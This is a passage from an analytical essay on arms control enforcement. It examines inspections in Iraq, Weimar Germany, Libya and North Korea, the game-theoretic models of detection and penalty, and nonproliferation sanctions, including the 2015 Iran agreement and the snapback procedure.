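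Some of those involved disputed this account. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's first chairman, doubted that anyone could have hidden antennas in equipment that Iraqi agents were always taking apart. His successor, Richard Butler, told associates that if the story was true, the two of them had been "played for suckers". In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM.

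UNSCOM's leaders did know about another operation, which used commercial scanners to listen to the Iraqi units that moved contraband to hide it from inspectors. Those units also protected Saddam, and an American official told Gellman that the organisations responsible for concealment and for Saddam's security were "one and the same". An inspector who followed the hidden weapons was therefore bound to learn how Saddam's guards worked, at a time when the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him.

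Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains Iraq's behaviour better than hidden weapons do. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to places connected with the regime's security, such as Saddam's palaces and the offices of his Special Security Organisation. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams, and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

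Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Within weeks, two American newspapers reported that information gathered through UNSCOM had helped Washington target the regime in those strikes, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had listened to Iraq's security services, at UNSCOM's request, and had kept whatever UNSCOM did not need. It blamed Iraq for using the same people to hide weapons and protect the regime.

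Inspectors did not return until November 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war. UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, grouped the unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons into 29 clusters. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group then found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

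Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and the war would not have happened. The evidence for the trade-off is strong, but it fits the later years better than the early ones, when Iraq was hiding weapons work. Some of the obstruction also has a simpler explanation, which is that Iraq risked little by it. According to the Foreign Service Journal, delaying inspectors for an hour or two would probably have led to continued sanctions and very limited strikes.

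It is less certain that full access would have prevented the war. MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) pointed out two months before the invasion that overthrowing Saddam was American policy and that no other member of the Security Council shared it. A government that wants to remove a regime may not be satisfied by proof that the regime's weapons are gone. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections could have proved the absence of weapons, since the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in a country that American troops had already occupied.

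A neutral inspector ought to ease the trade-off, because it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else confidential. UNSCOM was meant to be neutral, but it depended on technicians and equipment that governments lent it, and the United States used them for its own purposes. A 1999 UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible and limiting monitoring to what the Security Council's resolutions required (Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*).

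### Germany after the First World War

The victors of 1918 had even wider rights in Germany. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Allied officers could go anywhere in the country as often as they wished, and Germany paid their costs. According to Fred Tanner in the UN disarmament research institute's *From Versailles to Baghdad* (2023), about 400 officers, with some 1,000 supporting staff, carried out 33,381 control missions between 1919 and 1927. They could work for about 39 months of that period, so they averaged roughly 28 missions a day. At that pace they would have matched the IAEA's worldwide total for 2025 in under four months.

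Allied inspectors achieved a great deal in Germany, which by the spring of 1922 had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. A general inspection after the Ruhr crisis, with more than 2,000 visits over five months, found that Germany had complied with 95% of the terms. The Allies considered the other 5% serious enough to delay their withdrawal from the occupied Rhineland. Their complaints included the survival of the banned General Staff and the training of irregular forces.

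The inspectors worked among people who hated them, and in 1924 crowds in two Bavarian towns stoned their cars. In one Saxon factory the inspectors found 600 hidden gun barrels. To make up for the lack of official help, the commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they revealed. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, or about one for every three Germans, which is hard to believe.

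The German army moved some of its most important violations abroad, testing tanks and poison gas and training pilots in the Soviet Union, where Allied officers had no right to inspect. It told its own civilian government little about this work, and the inspectors never found firm proof of it. In late 1926 German Social Democrats leaked the story to the Manchester Guardian, but the Allies still agreed within days to withdraw the commission.

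By then Britain and France had disagreed for years about the purpose of the inspections. *The Treaty of Versailles, German Disarmament and the International Order* (2023) traces how their differences hampered the commission's work. France wanted to keep Germany weak, while Britain wanted to finish the inspections and bring its soldiers home. In 1923 the Allies changed the commission's voting from majority to unanimity, which gave British officers a veto, and its work slowed considerably. After Germany and its western neighbours guaranteed their common borders at Locarno in 1925, neither Britain nor France wanted a confrontation over German cheating.

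Tanner thinks the resentment the inspections caused did more long-term harm than any gain in security could offset. He also doubts that German cheating in the 1920s mattered much to the size of Hitler's army. Even with every illegally trained man mobilised, the German forces of the time would have been smaller than France's active army alone, and they had no heavy weapons. Secret research on weapons and ship design was more serious, because it kept German industry from falling behind.

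### What coercion can open

There is a good case for coerced access. Iraq secretly expanded its nuclear programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and the IAEA, which inspected by consent, missed it. The Washington Institute later cited that failure as a reason not to accept softer inspections. Without its defeat in Kuwait, Iraq would not have accepted any bargain that let foreigners search its army bases, oversee the destruction of its missiles and install cameras at 300 sites. Germany would not have granted the Allies their powers voluntarily either, since its delegation at Versailles asked for disarmament without international supervision.

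Threats kept working for a while after the defeats. In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany visibly sped up its disarmament. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 when it faced an invasion. This supports a limited form of Choussat's claim, that military superiority gets inspectors into a country that would otherwise refuse them.

Carrying out the threat, however, disrupted inspections. French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and German passive resistance suspended most inspections for almost two years. Iraq had no inspections for almost four years after it was bombed in December 1998. Iran has likewise kept inspectors away from its bombed enrichment plants.

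Inspections that depend on superior strength can also end while the inspecting powers are still stronger. The inspections of Germany lapsed in 1927 and those of Iraq in 1998, each after seven or eight years, although the Allies were still much stronger than Germany and the United States far stronger than Iraq. The victors no longer agreed on what they wanted. By early 1999 Russia, France and China were calling for an end to the sanctions on Iraq, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. An authority that inspects by coercion needs both superiority and the will to keep using it, and a coalition can lose that will when its members want different things.

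### Libya

Libya gave up its weapons programmes without losing a war. It had been under sanctions for years, mainly because of its part in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Libyan intelligence officers approached their British counterparts and offered to negotiate. A former American official later said there was an explicit deal that Washington would lift its sanctions if Libya verifiably dismantled its programmes. In October, German and Italian authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and on 19 December Libya publicly renounced nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

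Libya opened up quickly. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried away about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, and in March another flight took 13 kg of highly enriched uranium to Russia. The IAEA reported prompt and unhindered access to every location it had asked to see. The United States had lifted most of its sanctions by the end of September 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States* (2018) gives this sequence and reports a disagreement about Libya's motives. Bush administration officials credited the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of the ship, while outside experts gave more weight to years of sanctions and diplomacy.

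The timing doesn't settle this. Libya made its offer just before the invasion, when troops were visibly gathering, but it had already offered to give up its chemical weapons in secret talks in 1999, and American officials had told it to settle the Lockerbie case first. In its announcement, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), Libya said that once the Lockerbie case was resolved, it had made sure that the Americans and British had no "secret agenda" against it. This is close to Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, because Libya was dealing with much stronger countries and agreed once it believed that they would not exploit its openness.

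In February 2011 an uprising against the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, turned into a civil war. The United States and its NATO allies bombed his forces, and rebels overthrew and killed him. Within weeks of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (PRI, 2011). A State Department spokesman replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its decision to give up nuclear weapons (Hwang (2011), in *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

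The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*, by Ludovica Castelli, reports that Ali Khamenei, as Iran's Supreme Leader, mocked Gaddafi for handing over his equipment in return for encouragement like sweets given to a child. Khamenei told Iranians that their country had increased its nuclear efforts instead. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam said the lesson was to be strong and never to trust NATO. Castelli adds that Libya was already disappointed by late 2004 because the weapons sales and security assurances it expected had not arrived.

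It is doubtful that Gaddafi would have stayed in power if he had kept his nuclear programme. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges and received two, and the IAEA found no sign that it had started to build a bomb. Castelli describes a programme so badly managed that money and black-market help could not rescue it, so it might well have produced nothing by 2011. The inspections did not cause the uprising either. But a government deciding whether to open its sites has to guess what stronger countries will do years later, and the leaders of those countries cannot bind their successors. In 2016 North Korea's state news agency named Saddam and Gaddafi together as rulers who were destroyed after giving up their nuclear programmes.

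## How detection and penalty combine to deter cheating

A government that has let inspectors in can still cheat. Whether it does depends on how likely they are to catch it and on what would happen next. Around 1960, the arms control debate was mostly about how to catch violators. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Fred Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He made the same point to a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

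### What can follow a detected breach

Iklé distinguished four consequences. Brad Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes what he expected from each:

- World opinion may turn against the violator. Iklé expected little from this, because the public soon forgets.
- The injured country may respond politically, for instance with sanctions. Iklé thought these would work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and that the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.
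- The injured country may restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. Iklé summed up how a cheater would see this as "heads you lose, tails we're even".
- The injured country may go further, treat the breach as proof of hostile intent and build up its forces until the violator is worse off than before it cheated.

Iklé thought the last of these deterred best, but it required a "double sacrifice": the injured country would have to pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race. He doubted that the United States and its allies would make it.

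Iklé was writing about a ban on nuclear tests, with the Soviet Union as the likely violator. Each side would soon be able to destroy the other, so a military attack was not a realistic punishment. He favoured a military build-up, which an equal can impose because it needs only money and resolve. This penalty did not depend on the kind of superiority that Choussat thinks a central authority must have.

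### The inspection game

Game theorists turned this reasoning into mathematics in the early 1960s, in studies that Iklé's future agency commissioned. A basic version appears in Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. Suppose that a state gets 0 if it complies, gains g if it cheats and inspectors miss it, and loses L if they catch it. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth on average

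(1 − p)g − pL

Complying is at least as good as cheating when this is zero or less, which rearranges to

p ≥ g/(g + L)

If the gain g is 10, the detection that the inspectors need depends on the penalty as follows:

| Loss if caught (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 40 | 20% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 0 | 100% |

The bottom row shows the case where the only response to cheating is to restore the military balance. A cheater who is caught then loses nothing, so even the smallest chance of escape makes cheating worthwhile, and better detection cannot make up for the missing penalty.

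As long as there is some chance of detection, inspection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the earlier example of 100 containers, checking three gave inspectors a 20% chance of detecting a diversion, and checking 21 gave them a 90% chance. To deter a diversion, the penalty has to be four times the gain at 20%, but only a ninth of the gain at 90%. Checking seven times as many containers therefore cuts the necessary penalty by a factor of 36. An authority with good access can deter cheating with a much weaker punishment.

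The gain also varies from state to state. A country with no dangerous enemies may see no benefit in a bomb, so g is zero or negative and it complies even if nobody checks. A ruler who believes that only a bomb will prevent an invasion may put g at 100 instead of 10. With L at 40, deterring this ruler takes a 71% chance of detection, compared with 20% when g is 10.

The simple formula assumes that a cheater who is caught loses the whole gain, but a state that finishes a weapon before anyone notices may keep it. Avenhaus allows for this in another model, in which the gain grows with the time the violation stays hidden. If a full year of undetected work is worth 10 and the penalty is 4, the cheater gains more than it loses whenever inspectors take more than 0.4 of a year, or about five months, to find the violation.

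False alarms make deterrence harder because a state that complies may suffer too. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability α, and each false accusation causes it a loss of f, the condition for deterrence becomes p ≥ (g + αf)/(g + L). With g and L both at 10, a 10% false alarm rate and a loss of 5 per false alarm raise the required detection rate from 50% to 52.5%. The effect is small here, but it grows if false accusations are frequent or if other states punish before establishing the facts.

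Officials and political scientists have often complained that these models treat states that ratified a treaty as potential cheats. Avenhaus replies that one must work out what a state would get by cheating to show that complying is the state's best choice.

### An inspector who commits in advance

Authorities that run inspections face temptations too, which Avenhaus illustrates with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If a ticket costs €2 and the fine is €40, checking one trip in twenty makes buying a ticket as attractive as riding without one. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. But if the checks worked perfectly, everybody would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. An authority that judges inspectors by what they catch will want to cut them back when they are succeeding at deterring cheating.

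The same thing can happen in arms control. Suppose an inspector loses 1 by carrying out an inspection, which always finds any violation. If the state cheats, the inspector's total loss is 20 if it finds the violation and 100 if it does not. The state gains 10 from an undetected violation and loses 40 from a detected one, so it complies if the chance of an inspection is at least 20%.

An inspector that decides each time whether to visit would skip the visit whenever it felt sure that the state was complying, and a state that expected no visit would cheat. In the only stable outcome, both act at random, with the inspector visiting 20% of the time and the state cheating in one period out of 81. The inspector then loses about 1.23 per period on average. If the inspector instead commits in advance to visiting at random slightly more than 20% of the time, the state does best by complying, and the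 inspector's only loss comes from the visits, about 0.2 per period. The state is almost exactly as well off as before.

Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Michael Maschler analysed it in 1966, and von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended it to a state that can cheat several times. In his version, the inspector announces the odds of an inspection, then uses a device that both sides can check, such as a roulette wheel, to settle each day whether to inspect. The state knows the odds but not the result. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, report that several international safeguards systems already announce their procedures in advance.

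The inspector's gain here comes entirely from commitment. The inspected state must believe that the visits will continue even after years of clean results, but the inspector does not need a stronger army than that state. A treaty, a secure budget and a public random draw would all help. The state would not believe a government that paid for inspections out of each year's spare money or called them off to improve relations.

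A fixed number of visits creates another weakness, because a state that can count them will wait until they run out. Von Stengel proves that the state complies while inspections remain, then cheats as often as it can after the last one. He suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency instead of a fixed number. Leadership does not create a penalty, so publishing the schedule cannot deter anyone if L is zero.

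### Who can impose the penalty

The other party to an agreement can punish cheating by resuming its own arming. Coe and Vaynman's model relies on this kind of penalty, in which a suspect caught cheating loses its share of the deal's value. This penalty suits two armed rivals that each care about the other's weapons, but it works less well elsewhere. Roberts points out that the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and would not rebuild them to punish Russia for keeping some. An NPT member without nuclear weapons that built a bomb in response to a neighbour's would also break the treaty.

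A coalition can impose a penalty that no single member could. Roberts counts nine changes since Iklé wrote in 1961, several of which favour coalitions. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many with their own bodies for handling complaints, and the Security Council had become the final judge of the main treaties. The worst violators, Iraq and North Korea, were isolated and far weaker than the United States, whereas Iklé was writing about a superpower.

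Roberts nevertheless concluded that the problem had "changed hardly at all". He found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance, except where the regime had changed, as in Russia. A violation of a treaty with many members threatens only some of them. Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach, as did East Asian states in Iraq's. Members also distrusted American evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to persuade American allies that the Soviet Union and its allies had used toxic weapons in Asia. Roberts added that some governments must find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it.

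The remaining case is a much stronger power acting more or less alone. In the early 1990s the Soviet Union had collapsed, the United States had no military equal, and inspectors had just caught a small, poor country in a false declaration.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2026

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. In May it gave the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material, and inspections began. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at a plant in its main nuclear complex at Yongbyon.

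Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and the liquid waste left over from separating it. The mix of isotopes in both depends on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match each other and the reactor's records. The samples did not match each other or the records. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), inconsistencies appeared by July 1992, about two months after inspections started. In January 1993 IAEA officials told North Korea that they could not rule out undeclared plutonium, in "grams or kilograms". The agency's rough figure for one bomb is eight kilograms.

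The inspectors wanted to take samples at two sites that they had reason to think held nuclear waste. They had visited one in September 1992, a building under military control that seemed to have a single storey, but later information indicated that it also had an underground level. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and that the agency was using information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites, a power that, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), it had never used before.

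North Korea refused and, on 12 March, gave three months' notice that it was leaving the treaty. It blamed American nuclear threats and said the agency was no longer impartial. American and South Korean forces had just resumed their joint military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi war". The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and referred the case to the Security Council, which in May called on the country to comply.

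In a document that the United Nations (1995) circulated, North Korea later blamed the discrepancy on a mistake in the agency's calculations and on solution from an early experiment that had got into the waste tank. It also complained that the agency had demanded the special inspection the day after a team returned to Vienna, before anyone had redone the calculations. Sampling the two sites could have tested this explanation, but North Korea did not allow it.

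American diplomats persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect, according to another United Nations account. Inspectors could then do little more than maintain seals and cameras. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel from its working reactor so hastily that the agency could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have shown how much plutonium was missing. The Board penalised North Korea by suspending technical assistance, except for medical projects. Three days later, North Korea left the agency.

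Any heavier penalty had to come from governments. Roberts reports that China had explicitly ruled out sanctions, and that neither China nor Russia would support a war. A war would also have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme and eventually dismantle it. In return, the United States would arrange for shipments of fuel oil and for two modern power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material.

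By the logic of the inspection game, this was a strange response to a breach, since the violator gained benefits by giving up what it should not have had. But the agreement froze two unfinished reactors with a combined planned output fifty times that of the working one, and North Korea never completed them. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years to check the freeze. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in bringing North Korea to the decision, so the threat of a penalty may have contributed.

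The IAEA never settled the original question. According to its *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main issues. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had acknowledged a separate programme to enrich uranium. The consortium carrying out the reactor project stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea lifted the freeze, cut the seals, disabled the cameras and, on the 27th, ordered the inspectors out. The oil was part of what North Korea received for admitting inspectors, so stopping it as a penalty also ended the inspections.

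In January 2003 North Korea revived its suspended notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and said it would be out the next day. It tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 under a new agreement, but North Korea expelled them in 2009 and has not readmitted them. By September 2017 it had carried out five more nuclear tests.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads. The programme is still growing. In November 2026 Grossi told the IAEA Board that North Korea had finished the exterior of another extension to its original enrichment plant at Yongbyon, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026). The IAEA now monitors the work through satellite images and public sources. It lists enrichment at Yongbyon,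 Kangson and Kusong, while a South Korean minister said in 2025 that four plants were operating daily. Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, calls the country's nuclear status "absolute". The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that Kim Jong Un will return to talks only if Washington drops its "hostile policy" and respects that status.

Detection worked in North Korea, but the response failed, even though the strongest military power in the world wanted it to succeed. Laboratory samples exposed the country's false declaration within months, and the United States learned of the enrichment programme while inspectors were confined to the plutonium sites. Choussat attributes American weakness towards North Korea to the country's nuclear weapons, but the failure began 13 years before its first nuclear test. The threat of conventional retaliation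 against a nearby American ally, together with China's opposition, was already enough to protect North Korea.

A defender of Choussat's claim could say that the United States therefore never had a strategic advantage, because it could not win with acceptable losses. That reading makes the claim consistent with this case, but few central authorities will ever meet such a standard if the only superpower did not meet it against a country of about 21 million people. The case also does not show that an enforcer can do without superiority, because a weaker United States would probably have achieved even less.

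### Why most members comply

Most members of the treaty seem to keep its rules, though North Korea is an exception. One explanation is that a great power backs the rules. On this view, the threat of punishment deters cheating so well that nobody needs to carry it out, and the few failures reveal little about how often it works.

Roberts offers some evidence for this. Officials from countries that had given up weapons or weapons programmes said privately that their governments were again debating whether they had been right to rely on arms control and the United States. He warned that if Washington failed to protect its allies against Iraq and North Korea, they might lose faith in its guarantees, and that nuclear weapons would then probably spread further.

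These officials, however, were worried about protection, which works differently from punishment. In the inspection game, a security guarantee lowers g, because a country with a strong ally gains less from having its own bomb. The guarantee need not raise L. The guarantor has to be strong enough to deter the protected country's enemies, but it does not need to be able to defeat the protected country itself.

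The rival explanation is that most members never wanted nuclear weapons. Many have no reactor, and for a small country with peaceful neighbours a bomb would be expensive and add little safety. For these states g is at or below zero, so neither inspections nor threats explain their compliance. Inspections still help them by showing that their neighbours are complying.

It is hard to tell these explanations apart, because a state that fears punishment and a state that has no interest in a bomb both do nothing. North Korea's success provides a rough test. If fear of enforcement were holding most members back, more of them should have tried to build a bomb after North Korea did. Roberts warned in 2001 that failure in both North Korea and Iraq could unravel the whole regime, but thought that failure in only one would arguably just weaken it. In the twenty years since North Korea's first test,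 no other member has left the treaty, and South Korea and Japan, the two neighbours with most to fear, have not built weapons. This counts against the idea that threats are what restrain most members. But the United States protects both South Korea and Japan, so their restraint does not show what they would have done without a great power's protection.

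## Sanctions and the market power behind them

In the early 1970s, as the United States was withdrawing some of its troops from South Korea, President Park Chung Hee's government secretly began a nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned Seoul that it was risking both the alliance and loans for its power reactors. South Korea gave up the purchase in January 1976.

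Taiwan had a similar programme, based on a Canadian research reactor. Taiwan relied on the United States for weapons and reactor fuel, and in 1977 it stopped its plutonium work when Washington demanded it. It later resumed the work in secret. In 1988 a senior scientist who had been spying for the CIA defected, and Taiwan closed the reactor permanently under American pressure.

Washington could pressure both governments because they could not easily replace what it supplied. Sanctions, the penalties short of force that governments impose on each other, depend on the same condition.

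### How sanctions raise the cost of a bomb

Sanctions can limit the resources for a weapons programme or change a government's motives for having one, as Jacob (2023) argues from the cases of Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Iran. Bans on trade and technology mainly limit resources. Centrifuges need special steel, carbon fibre and vacuum equipment that few companies make, so a ban can delay a programme for years if the governments of all those companies join it, but one willing supplier can undo the ban.

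The United States has lost much of this power. During the Cold War it and the Soviet Union dominated the nuclear industry and could set conditions for their customers. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, report that construction has begun on 33 foreign-built power reactors since 2000. American companies supplied four of them, and Chinese and Russian companies supplied 19. When Vietnam negotiated a nuclear agreement with Washington in 2014, it made only a non-binding statement that it would not enrich uranium. Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors with fewer conditions.

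Banking exclusion relies on control of a currency. Most oil is priced in dollars, and a foreign bank usually needs an account at an American bank to make dollar payments. The US government can order American banks to close that account. Anderson and colleagues draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the centre of a financial network can monitor payments and shut others out. They say this gives the state more influence than its share of trade alone would. This power may therefore outlast a decline in American military or industrial strength.

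Secondary sanctions extend the penalty to third parties, by making a foreign company choose between the target's market and the sanctioning state's. Suppose that a company earns B from the target and A from business that needs dollars or American customers, and that q is the chance that Washington will cut it off for trading with the target. It does better to stop trading if

qA > B

A bank that earns $20 million a year from Iran and $1 billion from dollar business should leave Iran if it thinks staying carries more than a 2% chance of losing its dollar business. A small Chinese refinery with no American business has no such access to lose, so the threat cannot directly deter it. Trade with a sanctioned country therefore tends to move to companies like this.

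### Whom the threat deters

Imposed sanctions succeeded in stopping nuclear programmes in only three of 22 cases (14%), according to figures from a 2018 book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, which Matthew Fuhrmann reviews in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*. Miller had already argued that this record is misleading.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) found that since the late 1970s sanctions had deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but had been ineffective against programmes already under way. He drew on a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat of sanctions became credible because Congress passed laws requiring penalties, and it worked on states that depended on the United States. His book measures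 this dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and American troops in the country.

The threat of sanctions can work even if imposed sanctions rarely do, as an invented example shows. Suppose twenty governments each value a bomb at 10 units. Sanctions would do 40 units of harm to sixteen of them, which depend on the United States, and only 2 to the other four. The sixteen never start a programme. The four start one and continue under sanctions, because they value a bomb more than what they lose. Counting only imposed sanctions gives no successes in four attempts, although the threat stopped 80% of the possible programmes.

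The historical pattern fits this. Nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014), he contrasts the earlier group, which included American friends such as South Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan, Israel and France, with the later group of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. South Korea and Taiwan had begun before the new laws and had not expected sanctions, which helps explain why they gave in under pressure.

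Miller's measure of dependence counts American troops, which is a weakness because a state that hosts them has less need of a bomb as well as a lot to lose from sanctions. But protection alone can't explain the change over time, since South Korea and Taiwan had American protection when they started their programmes.

Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology also formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, to restrict what they sold. Fuhrmann asks whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused some of the effect, although he notes that Miller's result holds whether or not the statistics control for treaty membership. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which also worked to stop its friends from acquiring the bomb. If he is right, Washington's economic power was enough only because its main rival wanted the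 same thing.

Miller's finding also limits what North Korea's success shows about other states. North Korea hardly depended on the United States, so a trading nation such as South Korea could learn little from North Korea's survival under sanctions about how much it would suffer itself. Fear of sanctions may restrain more states than the treaty's survival after 2006 suggests.

This kind of threat works on friends and customers. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) adds that states with nuclear power programmes have more to lose from sanctions. The threat also requires a government willing to punish its friends. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States put nonproliferation aside in Pakistan's case because it needed Pakistan's help.

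### Iran and the 2015 agreement

Iran did not depend on the United States, so the United States needed a coalition to hurt it. The Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010, and Russia and China voted for the last and strongest. At the end of 2011 Congress threatened to shut out foreign banks that handled oil payments through Iran's central bank, but exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over one million in 2013.

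Iran kept building centrifuges throughout and more than doubled the number installed. But in June 2013 Iranians elected a president, Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to get the sanctions lifted, and an interim agreement followed in November. Miller thinks broad international sanctions cost Iran more than it had expected. The negotiating powers also made a concession by accepting some enrichment in Iran. Anderson and colleagues quote the American official Colin Kahl, who said the other powers had "no appetite" for insisting on permanent dismantlement.

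The final agreement of July 2015 limited Iran to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67% and to about 5,000 working centrifuges at its main plant. In return, the other parties lifted the UN sanctions and most of the American and European nuclear sanctions. Inspectors gained much more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement allows. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016 and agreed to let inspectors monitor its production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and its supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. This monitoring would have made it much harder to equip a secret plant and supply it with uranium.

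The agreement also set a 24-day limit on disputes over access to undeclared sites. If Iran and the inspectors could not agree, a commission of the eight parties would decide by at least five votes. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU had five votes between them, so they could approve a visit even if Iran, Russia and China all objected.

The IAEA regularly reported that Iran was keeping its uranium within the limits. In 2016 it twice found Iran slightly over a separate limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and Iran shipped the excess abroad. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, because President Donald Trump wanted a deal that also covered missiles and Iran's conduct in the region.

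American market power was most evident in the months that followed. Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep the agreement, so they set up a company to trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed only one transaction, and most large European companies left Iran rather than risk their American business. Their governments could change neither A nor q in the inequality above.

But the sanctions damaged verification. Iran exceeded the limits from July 2019, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% two months later. It also found customers beyond the reach of American pressure. Anderson and colleagues note that by 2022 Iran was selling more oil to China than in 2017, before the sanctions returned. They also cite a survey in which 72% of Iranians agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile.

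Sanctions deter only if a state that complies can expect to avoid them. Avenhaus's condition for false alarms gives a rough measure of this. Suppose a state gains 10 from undetected cheating and loses 40 if sanctioned, whether or not it has cheated. If a complying state is never sanctioned, inspectors need to catch 20% of violations. If it expects an even chance of sanctions despite complying, they need to catch 60%. If it is sure to be sanctioned anyway, even perfect detection gives it no reason to comply.

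Miller came to a similar view in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). He wrote that Washington had punished Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran even after they took steps to limit their programmes. He suggested involving Congress more closely in deals to limit such programmes, so that the next president would be less likely to abandon them, and delivering sanctions relief quickly.

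### The return of UN sanctions

The negotiators of the 2015 agreement expected that Russia or China might one day use a veto to protect Iran. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, therefore included a procedure that became known as snapback. A party could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, since a permanent member could block continued relief but not the return of sanctions.

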